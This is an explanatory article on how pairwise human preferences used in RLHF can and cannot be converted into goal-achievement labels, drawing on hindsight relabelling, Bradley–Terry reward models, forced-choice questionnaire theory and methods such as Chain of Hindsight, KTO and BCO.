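# Turning comparative human preferences into goal-achievement labels

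## Goal labels, hindsight relabelling and pairwise preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, a rater reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, which gives a pairwise preference. Multi-goal training, an approach from robotics, trains one model to pursue many goals and requires knowing which goal each output achieved. A goal label states that an output achieved a given goal, reached a given level of some attribute or met a given standard. A preference compares two outputs, whereas a goal label relates one output to a goal, so reformatting preferences is not enough to produce goal labels. Methods for converting one into the other must add something that the preferences don't contain, and they differ mainly in what they add.

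### Goals and relabelling

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action from the state it is in. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input. It may choose different actions in the same state for different goals, so one trained model can serve many goals. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, write such a policy as π: S × G → A, where S is the set of states, G the set of goals and A the set of actions. The idea applies easily to text. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the goal is an additional input such as "for a beginner" or "in under fifty words". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, treat the instruction as the goal.

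Developers need a reward to train such a policy. The simplest reward depends only on whether the system has achieved the goal. In the robot experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, it is −1 at every step at which the goal remains unmet and 0 once the robot meets it. This reward spares engineers the sometimes considerable work of designing a graded one. But an untrained robot almost never meets the goal, so nearly every attempt receives the same string of −1s, which gives the learning algorithm no way to distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

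Hindsight experience replay is a remedy for this, as one of the paper's own tasks shows. A robot arm has to hit a puck so that it slides along a slippery table and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. Suppose the target is 40 cm away, anything within 20 cm of it counts as a hit, and the puck stops at 70 cm. The robot has missed, and an ordinary algorithm stores the attempt as a failure. Hindsight experience replay stores it twice, once with the original target and once as if the target had been at 70 cm. With the second target, the same movements are a success, and the policy can learn from them how to send a puck 70 cm. This hindsight relabelling replaces the goal that an output was meant to achieve with one that it did achieve, so the output becomes a training example of success.

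Relabelling is legitimate because the target influenced which movements the robot chose but not how the puck slid after the arm struck it. The same stroke would have sent the puck to the same place if the target had been at 70 cm. The method requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen while pursuing a different goal. It also keeps the original version of each attempt, so the data still include the fact that this stroke does not reach 40 cm.

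Relabelling needs a relabelling function, m, and a satisfaction check, f. The relabelling function takes the state at the end of the attempt and returns a goal that this state achieves. The satisfaction check takes a state and a goal and returns 1 if the state achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. For any state s, the check must return 1 when given s and the goal m(s), or in symbols f<sub>m(s)</sub>(s) = 1.

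When goals are positions, m and the check can both be computed without a person judging the attempt. The simulator already stores the puck's location in the same coordinates as the goal, so m only has to return that location. The check then compares the distance between the puck and the target with the tolerance of 20. For the original target, the distance is |40 − 70| = 30, which exceeds the tolerance, so the result is 0. For the relabelled target, it is |70 − 70| = 0, so the result is 1.

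Andrychowicz and colleagues call the assumption that such an m exists "not very restrictive", which is true when goals are positions. The assumption is much more restrictive when goals are sentences. Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, consider a robot that is told to "reach the green cube" and reaches the blue one. The proper relabelling is obvious to a human observer, but the final state consists of data such as joint angles and object positions, not sentences. Many different states would also fit the same sentence. In one version of their method, a hard-coded generator written for that simulated environment supplies the new instruction, and in another, a second model learns to produce it. To check whether the robot has followed an instruction, they replace the distance formula with a task-specific condition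 that tests whether it has touched the object named in the instruction.

In *ETHER*, Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) point out that hindsight experience replay takes both the goal check and the relabelling function as given, but that usually nobody can supply them when goals are in natural language. (They describe the original method as limited to goals that are themselves states. This is slightly too strict, since the puck's position is only part of the simulator's state, but it does not affect their argument.) They also note that a system that has to learn both functions itself can go wrong in two ways. If the check returns 1 for every state and every goal, all relabelled attempts count as successes. If the relabelling function proposes the same few goals whatever happened, the policy has almost nothing to tell apart. Both risks also apply to text, where a goal such as "give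 a helpful answer" fits many outputs and a lenient enough judge will decide that it fits every output.

### Comparisons and the scores fitted to them

Developers of language models mostly have comparisons rather than coordinates. They take a prompt, sample two or more replies from the model, and ask a rater which is better. They then store the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected reply as a triple.

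Developers collect comparisons in different ways. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Raters could choose a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't be compared. The researchers recorded ties as half-and-half preferences and discarded the incomparable pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank four to nine replies at a time for InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that follow written instructions. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. Other developers offer a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They may still reduce the grade to a choice of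 A or B before training, which discards the strength of the preference, as Lambert notes of an early project with an eight-point scale in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Comparisons are popular partly because many of the qualities developers care about, such as tone, politeness or creativity, have no single correct answer for the model to imitate, and people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal reply, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters can give absolute scores instead, but they then have to apply the scale consistently over hundreds of items. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to provide than scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning their preferences. Their raters took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Comparisons also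 fit existing statistical models of choice. Lambert describes training on rankings as common practice, with ratings in a supporting role.

The next step is to turn a pile of comparisons into a score for each output. A reward model does this. It is usually a language model whose final layer has made way for one that outputs a single number, so that it reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score. To connect scores with choices, developers most often use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

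P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two replies to the same prompt, P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two replies. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) with e ≈ 2.718, converts any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

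A probability is appropriate here because raters do not always agree. In the InstructGPT project, training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one option is clearly better.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is small when the preferred reply scores well above the other and grows as it falls behind. Suppose the rater picked A, but the model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. The difference is −0.7, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of about 0.33, and the loss is about 1.1. Training then pushes r(A) up and r(B) down. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the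 probability the model gave to the reply the rater rejected, here 0.67, so it shrinks as the model's predictions improve. Over thousands of pairs, this amounts to a logistic regression on score differences. The finished reward model can score replies that no rater has seen, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that score well.

At no point in this procedure does anyone give the model a correct value for r(A). *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls a reward model *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)

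 a proxy that developers train from comparisons, and denies that it measures anything absolute.

### An example: vaccines for a ten-year-old

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of vaccines for a ten-year-old. Reply A compares the immune system to a team that practises against a weak opponent. It uses short sentences and familiar words, but falsely says that a vaccinated person can never catch the disease. Reply B correctly explains that protection varies and may fade. However, it relies on terms such as antigens, antibody titres and memory cells, and few ten-year-olds could follow it. The rater picks A. The developers store the prompt with A as the preferred reply and B as the rejected one, and training on this pair raises the reward model's score for A relative to its score for B.

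We can't tell from this record whether A is acceptable. A careful teacher might refuse to hand out either reply but still choose A if forced to pick one. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that the replies in a comparison may all be correct or all be incorrect.

The record also doesn't show which attribute decided the preference. The rater may have preferred A for its simplicity, friendliness or length, and may have either forgiven the mistake or missed it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even in a wrong answer, and a flat "never" sounds confident. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes preferences as a very sparse signal that carries little information about the rater's reasons. Preferences also depend a good deal on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues asked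 their raters to infer what the user wanted, and told them to put helpfulness first when criteria clashed in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could reasonably prefer A under the first instruction and B under the second. Because the stored triple doesn't include the criterion, the two judgements would look contradictory.

Like the puck that stopped at 70 cm, B missed its target, but it might be a decent answer to a request for an explanation aimed at a first-year biology student. Hindsight relabelling would keep B and change the goal to that request. This requires a relabelling function to produce the new goal and a satisfaction check to confirm that B meets it. The rater's choice provides neither, because it only shows that B is worse than A for this prompt. The reward model doesn't provide them on its own either. It evaluates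 one output at a time, as a satisfaction check must, but it returns a number instead of yes or no, and the only goal it receives is whatever the prompt contains.

People have tried to derive several kinds of label from records like this one. The simplest is success or failure, with A as the success and B as the failure. Another uses a success threshold, the minimum score at which an output counts as having achieved the goal, so A and B may both pass or both fail. A third scores each attribute separately. A might score high for simplicity and low for accuracy, and B the reverse, and each reply then serves as an example of its own combination of scores. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put such scores, one from each of several reward models, into the prompt and train the language model to produce the reply that received them. The label may also be a goal in words, either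 a single sentence such as "explain the idea in terms a child knows" or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for judging the output.

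## What a comparison leaves undetermined

Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, many different sets of scores fit the same preferences. Suppose a reward model gives vaccine reply A a score of 3 and reply B a score of 1. The probability that a rater picks A is then σ(2), or about 0.88. Subtracting 4 from both scores changes them to −1 and −3 but leaves the probability at 0.88.

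The training loss depends on the scores only through these probabilities, so it is also the same for both sets of scores. More raters or more pairs of the same kind would not help choose between them.

With a success threshold at zero, however, scores of 3 for A and 1 for B mean that both replies succeed, while scores of −1 and −3 mean that both fail. Scores of 1 and −1 fit the preference equally well, and then A succeeds and B fails. Of the four possible labellings, the preference for A rules out only the one in which B succeeds and A fails.

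The missing constant rarely matters to developers, because they mostly use reward models to find better replies to a given prompt. If they sample ten replies and keep the one with the highest score, adding 4 to all ten scores doesn't change which reply they keep. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model for this purpose only has to put replies in the right order, so any transformation of the true scores that preserves the order will do. Goal labels also require someone to decide where on the scale success begins.

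### One constant for each prompt

Raters normally compare two replies to the same prompt, so their comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. A developer could add 5 to every score for the vaccine prompt and subtract 10 from every score for a prompt about tax returns without changing any predicted preference. A reply that scores 2 on one prompt may therefore be much worse than a reply that scores 2 on another.

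In practice, a single network scores the replies to all prompts because, as Sun and colleagues explain, there are too few comparisons to estimate each reply's score separately. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing chatbots, has enough data to estimate one score per model, since its 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical preference dataset, each reply takes part in only one comparison, so N replies come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models get around this by predicting the score from features of the text, as a sports analyst might rate a new team from its line-up and funding before it has played.

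This lets a reward model apply what it has learned from one prompt to another, and it also means the network will produce a definite offset between the vaccine scores and the tax scores. But if raters never compared replies across the two prompts, their choices did not directly determine that offset, which depends instead on how the network generalises.

Comparisons across prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Suppose the model scores the two vaccine replies 3 and 1, and the two tax replies also 3 and 1. Raters then see the worse vaccine reply beside the better tax reply and decide which answers its own prompt better. If they split evenly, the two replies should have equal scores, so the tax scores have to fall by 2 relative to the vaccine scores. With enough such comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant remains undetermined for the whole dataset.

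Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, and argue that comparing across prompts is the better way to collect training data. Their aim is a more accurate ranking, though, and the constant added to every score remains undetermined. If every reply in the dataset is poor, cross-prompt comparisons rank the replies more coherently but don't reveal that they are all poor. These comparisons are also strange for a rater to make. To decide whether an explanation of vaccines is better than an answer about tax, raters need some idea of how well each meets its own request, which is close to the absolute judgement that comparisons were meant to avoid.

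### Distances between scores

The gaps between scores depend on how the developer put the pairs together. They aren't necessarily safer to interpret than the scores' level, even though adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the stored triples of prompt, winner and loser, without assuming that true scores exist. They show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser are independent draws from two distributions, p<sub>+</sub> for winners and p<sub>−</sub> for losers. Training then recovers the following score, up to a constant:

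r(x, y) = log(p<sub>+</sub>(y | x) / p<sub>−</sub>(y | x))

For a given prompt, a reply that is three times as common among the winners as among the losers scores log 3, or about 1.1, and one that is equally common in both groups scores 0. Some replies will score at least 0 even if the whole pool is bad, so 0 does not work as a success threshold.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the Bradley–Terry model does not fit, training finds the closest set of preference probabilities that the model can express. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. A developer who changes the mix of pairs can therefore change the scores even if raters would still judge every pair the same way.

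The same researchers apply this analysis to a common recipe for making pairs. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N replies from a language model, and a judge picks the best one as the winner. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, assume that every reply has a true quality, that there are no ties, and that the judge always finds the best of the N. They begin with a simplified version in which the loser is a fresh sample from the same language model, independent of the winner. Nobody checks this loser against the winner, so it is sometimes the better reply, which keeps the preference probabilities away from 0 and 1. The learned score is then

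r(x, y) = log(P<sub>BoN</sub>(y | x) / P<sub>base</sub>(y | x)) + c(x)

P<sub>base</sub> is the probability that the language model produces y in one attempt, P<sub>BoN</sub> is the probability that y is the best of N attempts, and c(x) is the free constant for the prompt. Let F be the probability that a single attempt is no better than y, and F<sup>−</sup> the probability that it is worse. The best of N attempts is y when none of them is better than y and they are not all worse, so P<sub>BoN</sub> = F<sup>N</sup> − (F<sup>−</sup>)<sup>N</sup>.

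Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores put replies in the correct order. But the scores depend on a reply's true quality only through its rank among the language model's other replies. When every individual reply is improbable, as long replies are, the score is approximately (N − 1) log F plus a constant, where F is the fraction of the model's replies that the reply is better than. If one reply is better than 90% of the samples and another is better than 45%, then with N = 2 their scores differ by log(0.90/0.45) = log 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.67. With N = 4, the difference is three times as large, about 2.08, and the probability is 0.89, even though the replies and the judge's standards are the same.

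The gap also depends on the sampling distribution. Suppose the developer changes the sampling so that more replies fall between these two, and the weaker one is now better than only 30% of the samples. With N = 2, the gap grows from log 2 to log 3, or about 1.10. Pukdee and colleagues suggest deliberately producing more replies in the part of the range where a developer most needs the reward model to distinguish between replies. A larger N also widens the gaps, but it leaves fewer comparisons among middling replies, where a success threshold will often lie.

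Most developers take the loser from the same batch of N replies, either at random or by picking the worst. With a perfect judge, the winner is then always truly better, so training can always reduce the loss by pushing the two scores further apart. No finite solution is optimal, and the size of the gaps depends on whatever limits the reward model's output. If the scores are bounded and the set of possible reward functions is convex, the result approaches the independent case as N grows. The upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) for a random loser and exponentially for the worst one. These guarantees are weakest for ordinary pairwise comparison, where N = 2.

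Human raters make mistakes and disagree, which usually keeps the reward gaps finite. The size of a gap then depends on how consistently raters choose one reply over the other, and they can be very consistent about a trivial difference. If two replies are identical except for a spelling mistake, nearly everyone who notices the mistake will pick the correctly spelled reply. The reward model would learn a wide gap between two replies that achieve almost exactly the same goals.

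### Goals hidden in pooled preferences

Suppose two replies explain vaccines, and 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. Fitted to this pair alone, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The raters may all apply the same standard, find the replies nearly equal, and choose somewhat erratically. Or 60% of them may want simplicity and always pick A, while 40% want accuracy and always pick B. Both cases produce the same lead, but they imply very different goal labels. In the first, A and B achieve the shared standard to a similar degree, while in the second, A is a clear example of a simple explanation and B of an accurate one.

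Asking each rater the same question several times would help to distinguish these explanations, because raters who choose erratically will sometimes reverse their choice, while those with a fixed priority will not. Preference datasets seldom include repeated judgements. The usual derivation of the Bradley–Terry model also assumes a shared standard. According to Sun and colleagues, it assumes that each reply has one fixed utility for a given prompt, that raters perceive this utility with some personal bias, and that the differences in bias are independent random draws from a logistic distribution. A rater who always wants simplicity violates the last assumption, because their bias always favours the simpler reply.

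Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied what happens to such disagreements in their 2023 paper *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's goal. They proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled preferences ranks replies by their Borda count.

The Borda count is a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter ranks the candidates, a candidate receives one point for every rival ranked below them, and the candidate with the most points wins. For pairwise preferences, a reply's Borda count is the sum of its win rates against all the other replies. If every pair is equally common in the data, it is fairly easy to see why the scores follow this order. Training stops improving the fit when the model's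 predicted win rates for each reply add up to the same total as its actual win rates:

Σ<sub>b</sub> σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ<sub>b</sub> P(a preferred to b)

The sums run over all replies b other than a. The left-hand side increases with r(a), so replies with larger totals on the right must have higher scores.

The result can be odd, as adding a reply C to the vaccine example shows. C is even harder to read than B, and its mistake is less serious than A's. The 60% who want simplicity rank the replies A, B, C, and the 40% who want accuracy rank them B, C, A. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry model gives the following probabilities.

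| Pair | Raters who prefer the first reply | Probability in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

A majority of raters prefer A to each of its rivals, but A's win rates add up to only 1.2. B's add up to 1.4 because everyone prefers B to C. B therefore receives the highest score, about 0.3 above A, and the model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A when only 40% do. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored higher than B. The pooled ranking of B, A, C doesn't match either group's ranking, so a threshold on this score would define success by a standard that none of the raters held.

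Real datasets rarely compare every pair equally often, so the theorem describes an idealised case. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to estimate a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide distribution can indicate that hidden context matters for a reply, but it doesn't identify the goals. Separating simplicity from accuracy requires further data or assumptions.

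### Forced choices in personality tests

Psychologists ran into a similar problem with forced-choice questionnaires. People can agree with every flattering statement on an ordinary personality questionnaire, but on a forced-choice one they have to choose among the statements. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) gives an example with four statements, about relaxing easily, being careful over detail, enjoying work with others and setting high standards. The respondent marks one as "most like me" and another as "least like me".

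The traditional scoring gives 2 points to the trait behind the "most" statement, 0 to the trait behind the "least" statement and 1 to each of the others. Every block of four statements therefore adds up to 4 points. A calm, careful, sociable and ambitious person ends up with the same total as someone who has none of these qualities. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they describe a person's traits only relative to one another. Giving the winner of a preference pair 1 point and the loser 0 has the same effect, because each pair adds up to 1 however good or bad the replies are.

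The fixed total distorts the scores' correlations as well as their levels. If a questionnaire measures k traits and their scores have equal variance, the average correlation between traits must be −1/(k − 1). With three traits, this is −0.5, even if the traits actually tend to occur together. The traits' covariances with any outside measure, such as job performance, must also add up to zero, so if one is positive, at least one other must be negative.

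Brown and Maydeu-Olivares measured these effects in a workplace questionnaire with 16 traits and 32 blocks of four statements. The 610 respondents both rated each statement from 1 to 5 and made the forced choices. Each person's average standardised score across the 16 traits ranged from −1.56 to 1.44 for the ratings, but only from −0.13 to 0.12 for the ipsative scores from the forced choices. The ipsative scores therefore hid nearly all of the difference between people who were generally high on the traits and people who were generally low. In a separate sample of 219 call-centre workers, ipsative scoring produced a correlation of −0.21 between flexibility and bonus pay, while the ratings showed no significant negative correlation for any trait.

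Their solution is a Thurstonian item response model, which builds on a theory of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each statement has some utility for the respondent, in this case how well it seems to describe them, and they choose the statement with the higher utility. The model relates this utility to a trait:

utility = μ + λη + ε

Here η is the person's level of the trait, λ (the loading) is how strongly the statement depends on that trait, μ is the statement's average utility, and ε is random error. For two statements about different traits, the choice depends on λ<sub>1</sub>η<sub>1</sub> − λ<sub>2</sub>η<sub>2</sub> and on the statements' average utilities and errors.

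If both loadings are 1, the choice depends only on the difference η<sub>1</sub> − η<sub>2</sub>, so a person with levels of 2 and 2 will answer like someone with −2 and −2. If the second statement instead describes a lack of the trait, such as having messy paperwork rather than tidy paperwork, its loading is −1. The choice then depends on the sum η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub>, which is 4 for the first person and −4 for the second. The first person, who is sociable and orderly, will choose the statement about enjoying company, while the second, who is unsociable and disorderly, will tend to choose the one about messy paperwork. Combining the sum with the difference gives both trait levels.

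*Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown, 2016) gives more general conditions under which this works. Sufficiently varied positive loadings can also determine the trait levels, so opposite loadings are not strictly necessary. In the usual design, each statement measures one trait, and several statements measure each trait. The method then fails if all the loadings within every block are equal, or if all the statements for each trait have the same loading, because some change in the trait levels leaves every choice probability unchanged. In the usual version of the model, zero is the average level among respondents, so it is not a standard of adequacy even when the method works.

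For the workplace questionnaire, the Thurstonian model restored most of the variation between people. Their average scores ranged from −1.22 to 1.03, and all the significant correlations with bonus pay were positive. The model improved the ranking of respondents on individual traits much less. The median correlation between forced-choice and rating scores was 0.68 when both were scored traditionally and 0.70 when both were scored with item response models.

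A design can meet Brown's conditions and still give poor estimates. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, simulated 2,000 respondents with known trait levels who answered blocks of three statements. With three uncorrelated traits and 27 blocks per trait, the reliability of the estimates, meaning their squared correlation with the true levels, was 0.95 when blocks mixed positive and negative loadings. When all the loadings were positive, reliability was 0.69, and the estimated correlations between traits were too low by 0.38 on average. With nine blocks per trait and true correlations of 0.3, reliability fell to 0.44 and the estimated correlations were too low by 0.70, so positively correlated traits appeared negatively correlated. The same problem occurred in three software packages.

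The loadings in these simulations varied between 0.65 and 0.95, so the model did not fail outright. But when the loadings are all positive and fairly similar, the choices contain much more information about differences between traits than about their general level. Bürkner and colleagues obtained accurate scores from positive loadings alone when they simulated 30 traits. With so many traits, few people are high or low on nearly all of them, so people differ less in general level and estimating it poorly matters less. Adding negative statements is statistically easier than adding traits, but job applicants can see which statement makes them look bad, and forced choice was introduced partly to avoid this.

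Frick, Brown and Wetzel (2021), in *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data*, are more optimistic about mixed blocks. In their simulations, such blocks gave scores that could be compared between people, and having only a few opposite statements did not reduce precision much, though it was still lower than with ratings. Among real respondents, forced-choice and true–false answers predicted outside criteria equally well, but the forced-choice scores agreed less with other measures of the same traits. Those measures used rating scales, which may share some biases with true–false answers, so the comparison may have been unfair to forced choice. Even so, the results provide no evidence that reconstructing absolute levels from comparisons works better than asking for a judgement on each statement.

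Preference data for language models lack most of the conditions that make the reconstruction possible. Questionnaire designers write each statement to measure a particular trait, and hundreds of people answer the same blocks. But a language model's reply combines accuracy, simplicity, tone and length in unknown proportions, and raters may compare it only once. A preference dataset also usually has no equivalent of the statement about messy paperwork.

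There is also a mismatch, because a questionnaire uses statements to measure people, whereas goal labels concern the replies, which take the place of the statements. Brown notes that even when the questionnaire determines the respondents' traits, the utilities of the statements are still known only up to an additive constant.

Reversing the roles doesn't solve this. Suppose each reply has a level of simplicity, s, and a level of accuracy, a, and a rater gives these attributes the weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>. If utility is a weighted sum, the choice between A and B depends on

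w<sub>1</sub>(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub>(a<sub>A</sub> − a<sub>B</sub>)

Raising the accuracy of both replies by the same amount doesn't change the comparison, because the rater applies the same weights to both. Every pair therefore has the equal loadings that make a questionnaire fail. Raters with different priorities could help separate simplicity from accuracy, but their choices wouldn't show whether either reply is accurate enough. To find that out, developers need an anchor, such as letting raters reject both replies.

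## Labelling the winner a success and the loser a failure

We can mark vaccine reply A as a success and reply B as a failure without collecting more data if we assume that every winner is good enough and no loser is.

### Chain of Hindsight

In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) turn each ranked pair into a single piece of text. For the vaccine pair, this could be the prompt, the word "Bad", reply B, the word "Good" and reply A. Liu et al. pick a template at random for each example, so the wording varies. One template introduces the winner with "A good summary" and the loser with "a worse summary".

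They then fine-tune a pretrained language model on these texts, so that it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They leave the feedback phrases out of the loss because including them makes the model worse at generating replies. In the paper's formula, the loss covers every token of both replies, but in its description of the training procedure, the loss is averaged over the last reply only. Under the formula, B becomes a training example for the goal "write a bad answer", which it achieved, so this is a form of hindsight relabelling. If the loss covers only the last reply and B comes first, B is only context for predicting A.

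The two replies in a pair are often similar, so the model could predict the later one fairly well by copying the earlier one. Liu and colleagues discourage this by hiding up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

To get a good reply from the finished model, a developer adds "Good" to the prompt. This prompt contains no bad reply to improve on, so "Good" has to work as an absolute standard, even though in training it marked whichever reply had won the comparison.

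The training data combined comparisons of dialogues, answers to questions and summaries of Reddit posts. To evaluate the results, 75 raters compared the model's outputs with those of several baselines and could declare a tie. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each side won, averaged over the criteria for each task.

| Baseline | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: baseline | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: baseline |
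|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 57.5 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuning on single labelled replies | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The single-reply baseline also uses good and bad labels but never shows the model two replies together. Chain of Hindsight's lead over it therefore suggests that some of the benefit comes from showing the model both replies. The wording of the feedback mattered less. When raters compared versions with and without the more detailed phrases, 74.3% of the comparisons were ties, and the detailed version won 15.1% and lost 10.6%.

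The gains varied by attribute. Chain of Hindsight led RLHF by 49.2% to 28.9% on coverage of important information, but only by 38.7% to 31.8% on accuracy. It also did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest models. The human evaluation also consisted of comparisons, so it doesn't show how many summaries were good enough by any fixed standard.

### Splitting the pair with KTO and BCO

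A developer can also split the pair into two records, one with the prompt, reply A and the label "success", and the other with the prompt, reply B and the label "failure". *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on records of this kind. These records can come from split pairs or from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

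KTO has no separate reward model. It scores a reply by how much more probable the reply has become since training began:

r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x))

Here π is the language model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before. *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, gives the loss for each record as follows:

- for a success, λ<sub>D</sub>(1 − σ(β(r − z<sub>0</sub>)))
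- for a failure, λ<sub>U</sub>σ(β(r − z<sub>0</sub>))

Training therefore pushes the scores of successes above the reference point z<sub>0</sub> and those of failures below it. The constant β controls how sharply the loss responds to the score, and the weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> can compensate when one kind of record greatly outnumbers the other. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies the same objective to a simple binary classifier and finds that it reduces to a variant of logistic regression.

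The reference point, z<sub>0</sub>, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. In theory, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π<sub>ref</sub>. In practice, the training program matches prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and uses 0 if the average is negative. It treats z<sub>0</sub> as a constant while updating the model. A reply scores above z<sub>0</sub> if its probability has risen by more than this drift, whether or not the reply meets a standard.

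Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), introduced by Jung, Han and colleagues in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), uses a more conventional loss, training the model like an ordinary classifier. The score includes β, so r = β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). The loss is −log σ(r − d) for a success and −log σ(d − r) for a failure. The reference point d is halfway between the average score of the successes and the average score of the failures, which the program tracks with a moving average. If every reply in the dataset is poor, d will still lie in the middle of their scores.

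BCO and KTO differ in how much a label affects training when it contradicts the current scores. Suppose a loser is an excellent reply and already scores 4 above the reference point, with β included in the score for both methods. In BCO, the gradient pushing its score down has size σ(4), or about 0.98. In KTO, with a weight of 1, it has size σ(4)(1 − σ(4)), or about 0.02. This false label therefore has almost no effect in KTO, but the same would be true of a correct label that contradicted the model's scores just as strongly.

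KTO and BCO also differ when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, so A is labelled a success in 60% of its records and B in 40% of its own. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, KTO raises A's score and lowers B's. For this pair alone, KTO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, however wide it already is, and the same would happen with a 51% majority. BCO's loss for this pair is lowest when A scores about 0.41 above d and B about 0.41 below it. This gap of about 0.81 is twice what the Bradley–Terry model gives for the same votes, because splitting the pair counts each vote twice, once for A and once for B.

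### How often the labels are wrong

The share of false labels depends on the base success rate, p, the share of all outputs that achieve the goal. Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021) work out this relationship for pairwise-comparison (Pcomp) classification in *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*. They draw two outputs at random and treat the first as the winner, but discard the pair if the first fails and the second succeeds, so a failure never ranks above a success.

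Suppose p = 0.2 and they draw 100 pairs. On average, both outputs succeed in 4 pairs, both fail in 64, only the first succeeds in 16, and only the second succeeds in 16. Discarding the last group leaves 84 pairs, with 20 successes among the winners, so just 24% of the "success" labels are true. In general, the probability that a winner is a true success is

p / (1 − p(1 − p))

At p = 0.8, the problem is with the losers instead. Both outputs succeed in 64 of the 84 remaining pairs, so 76% of the losers are successes.

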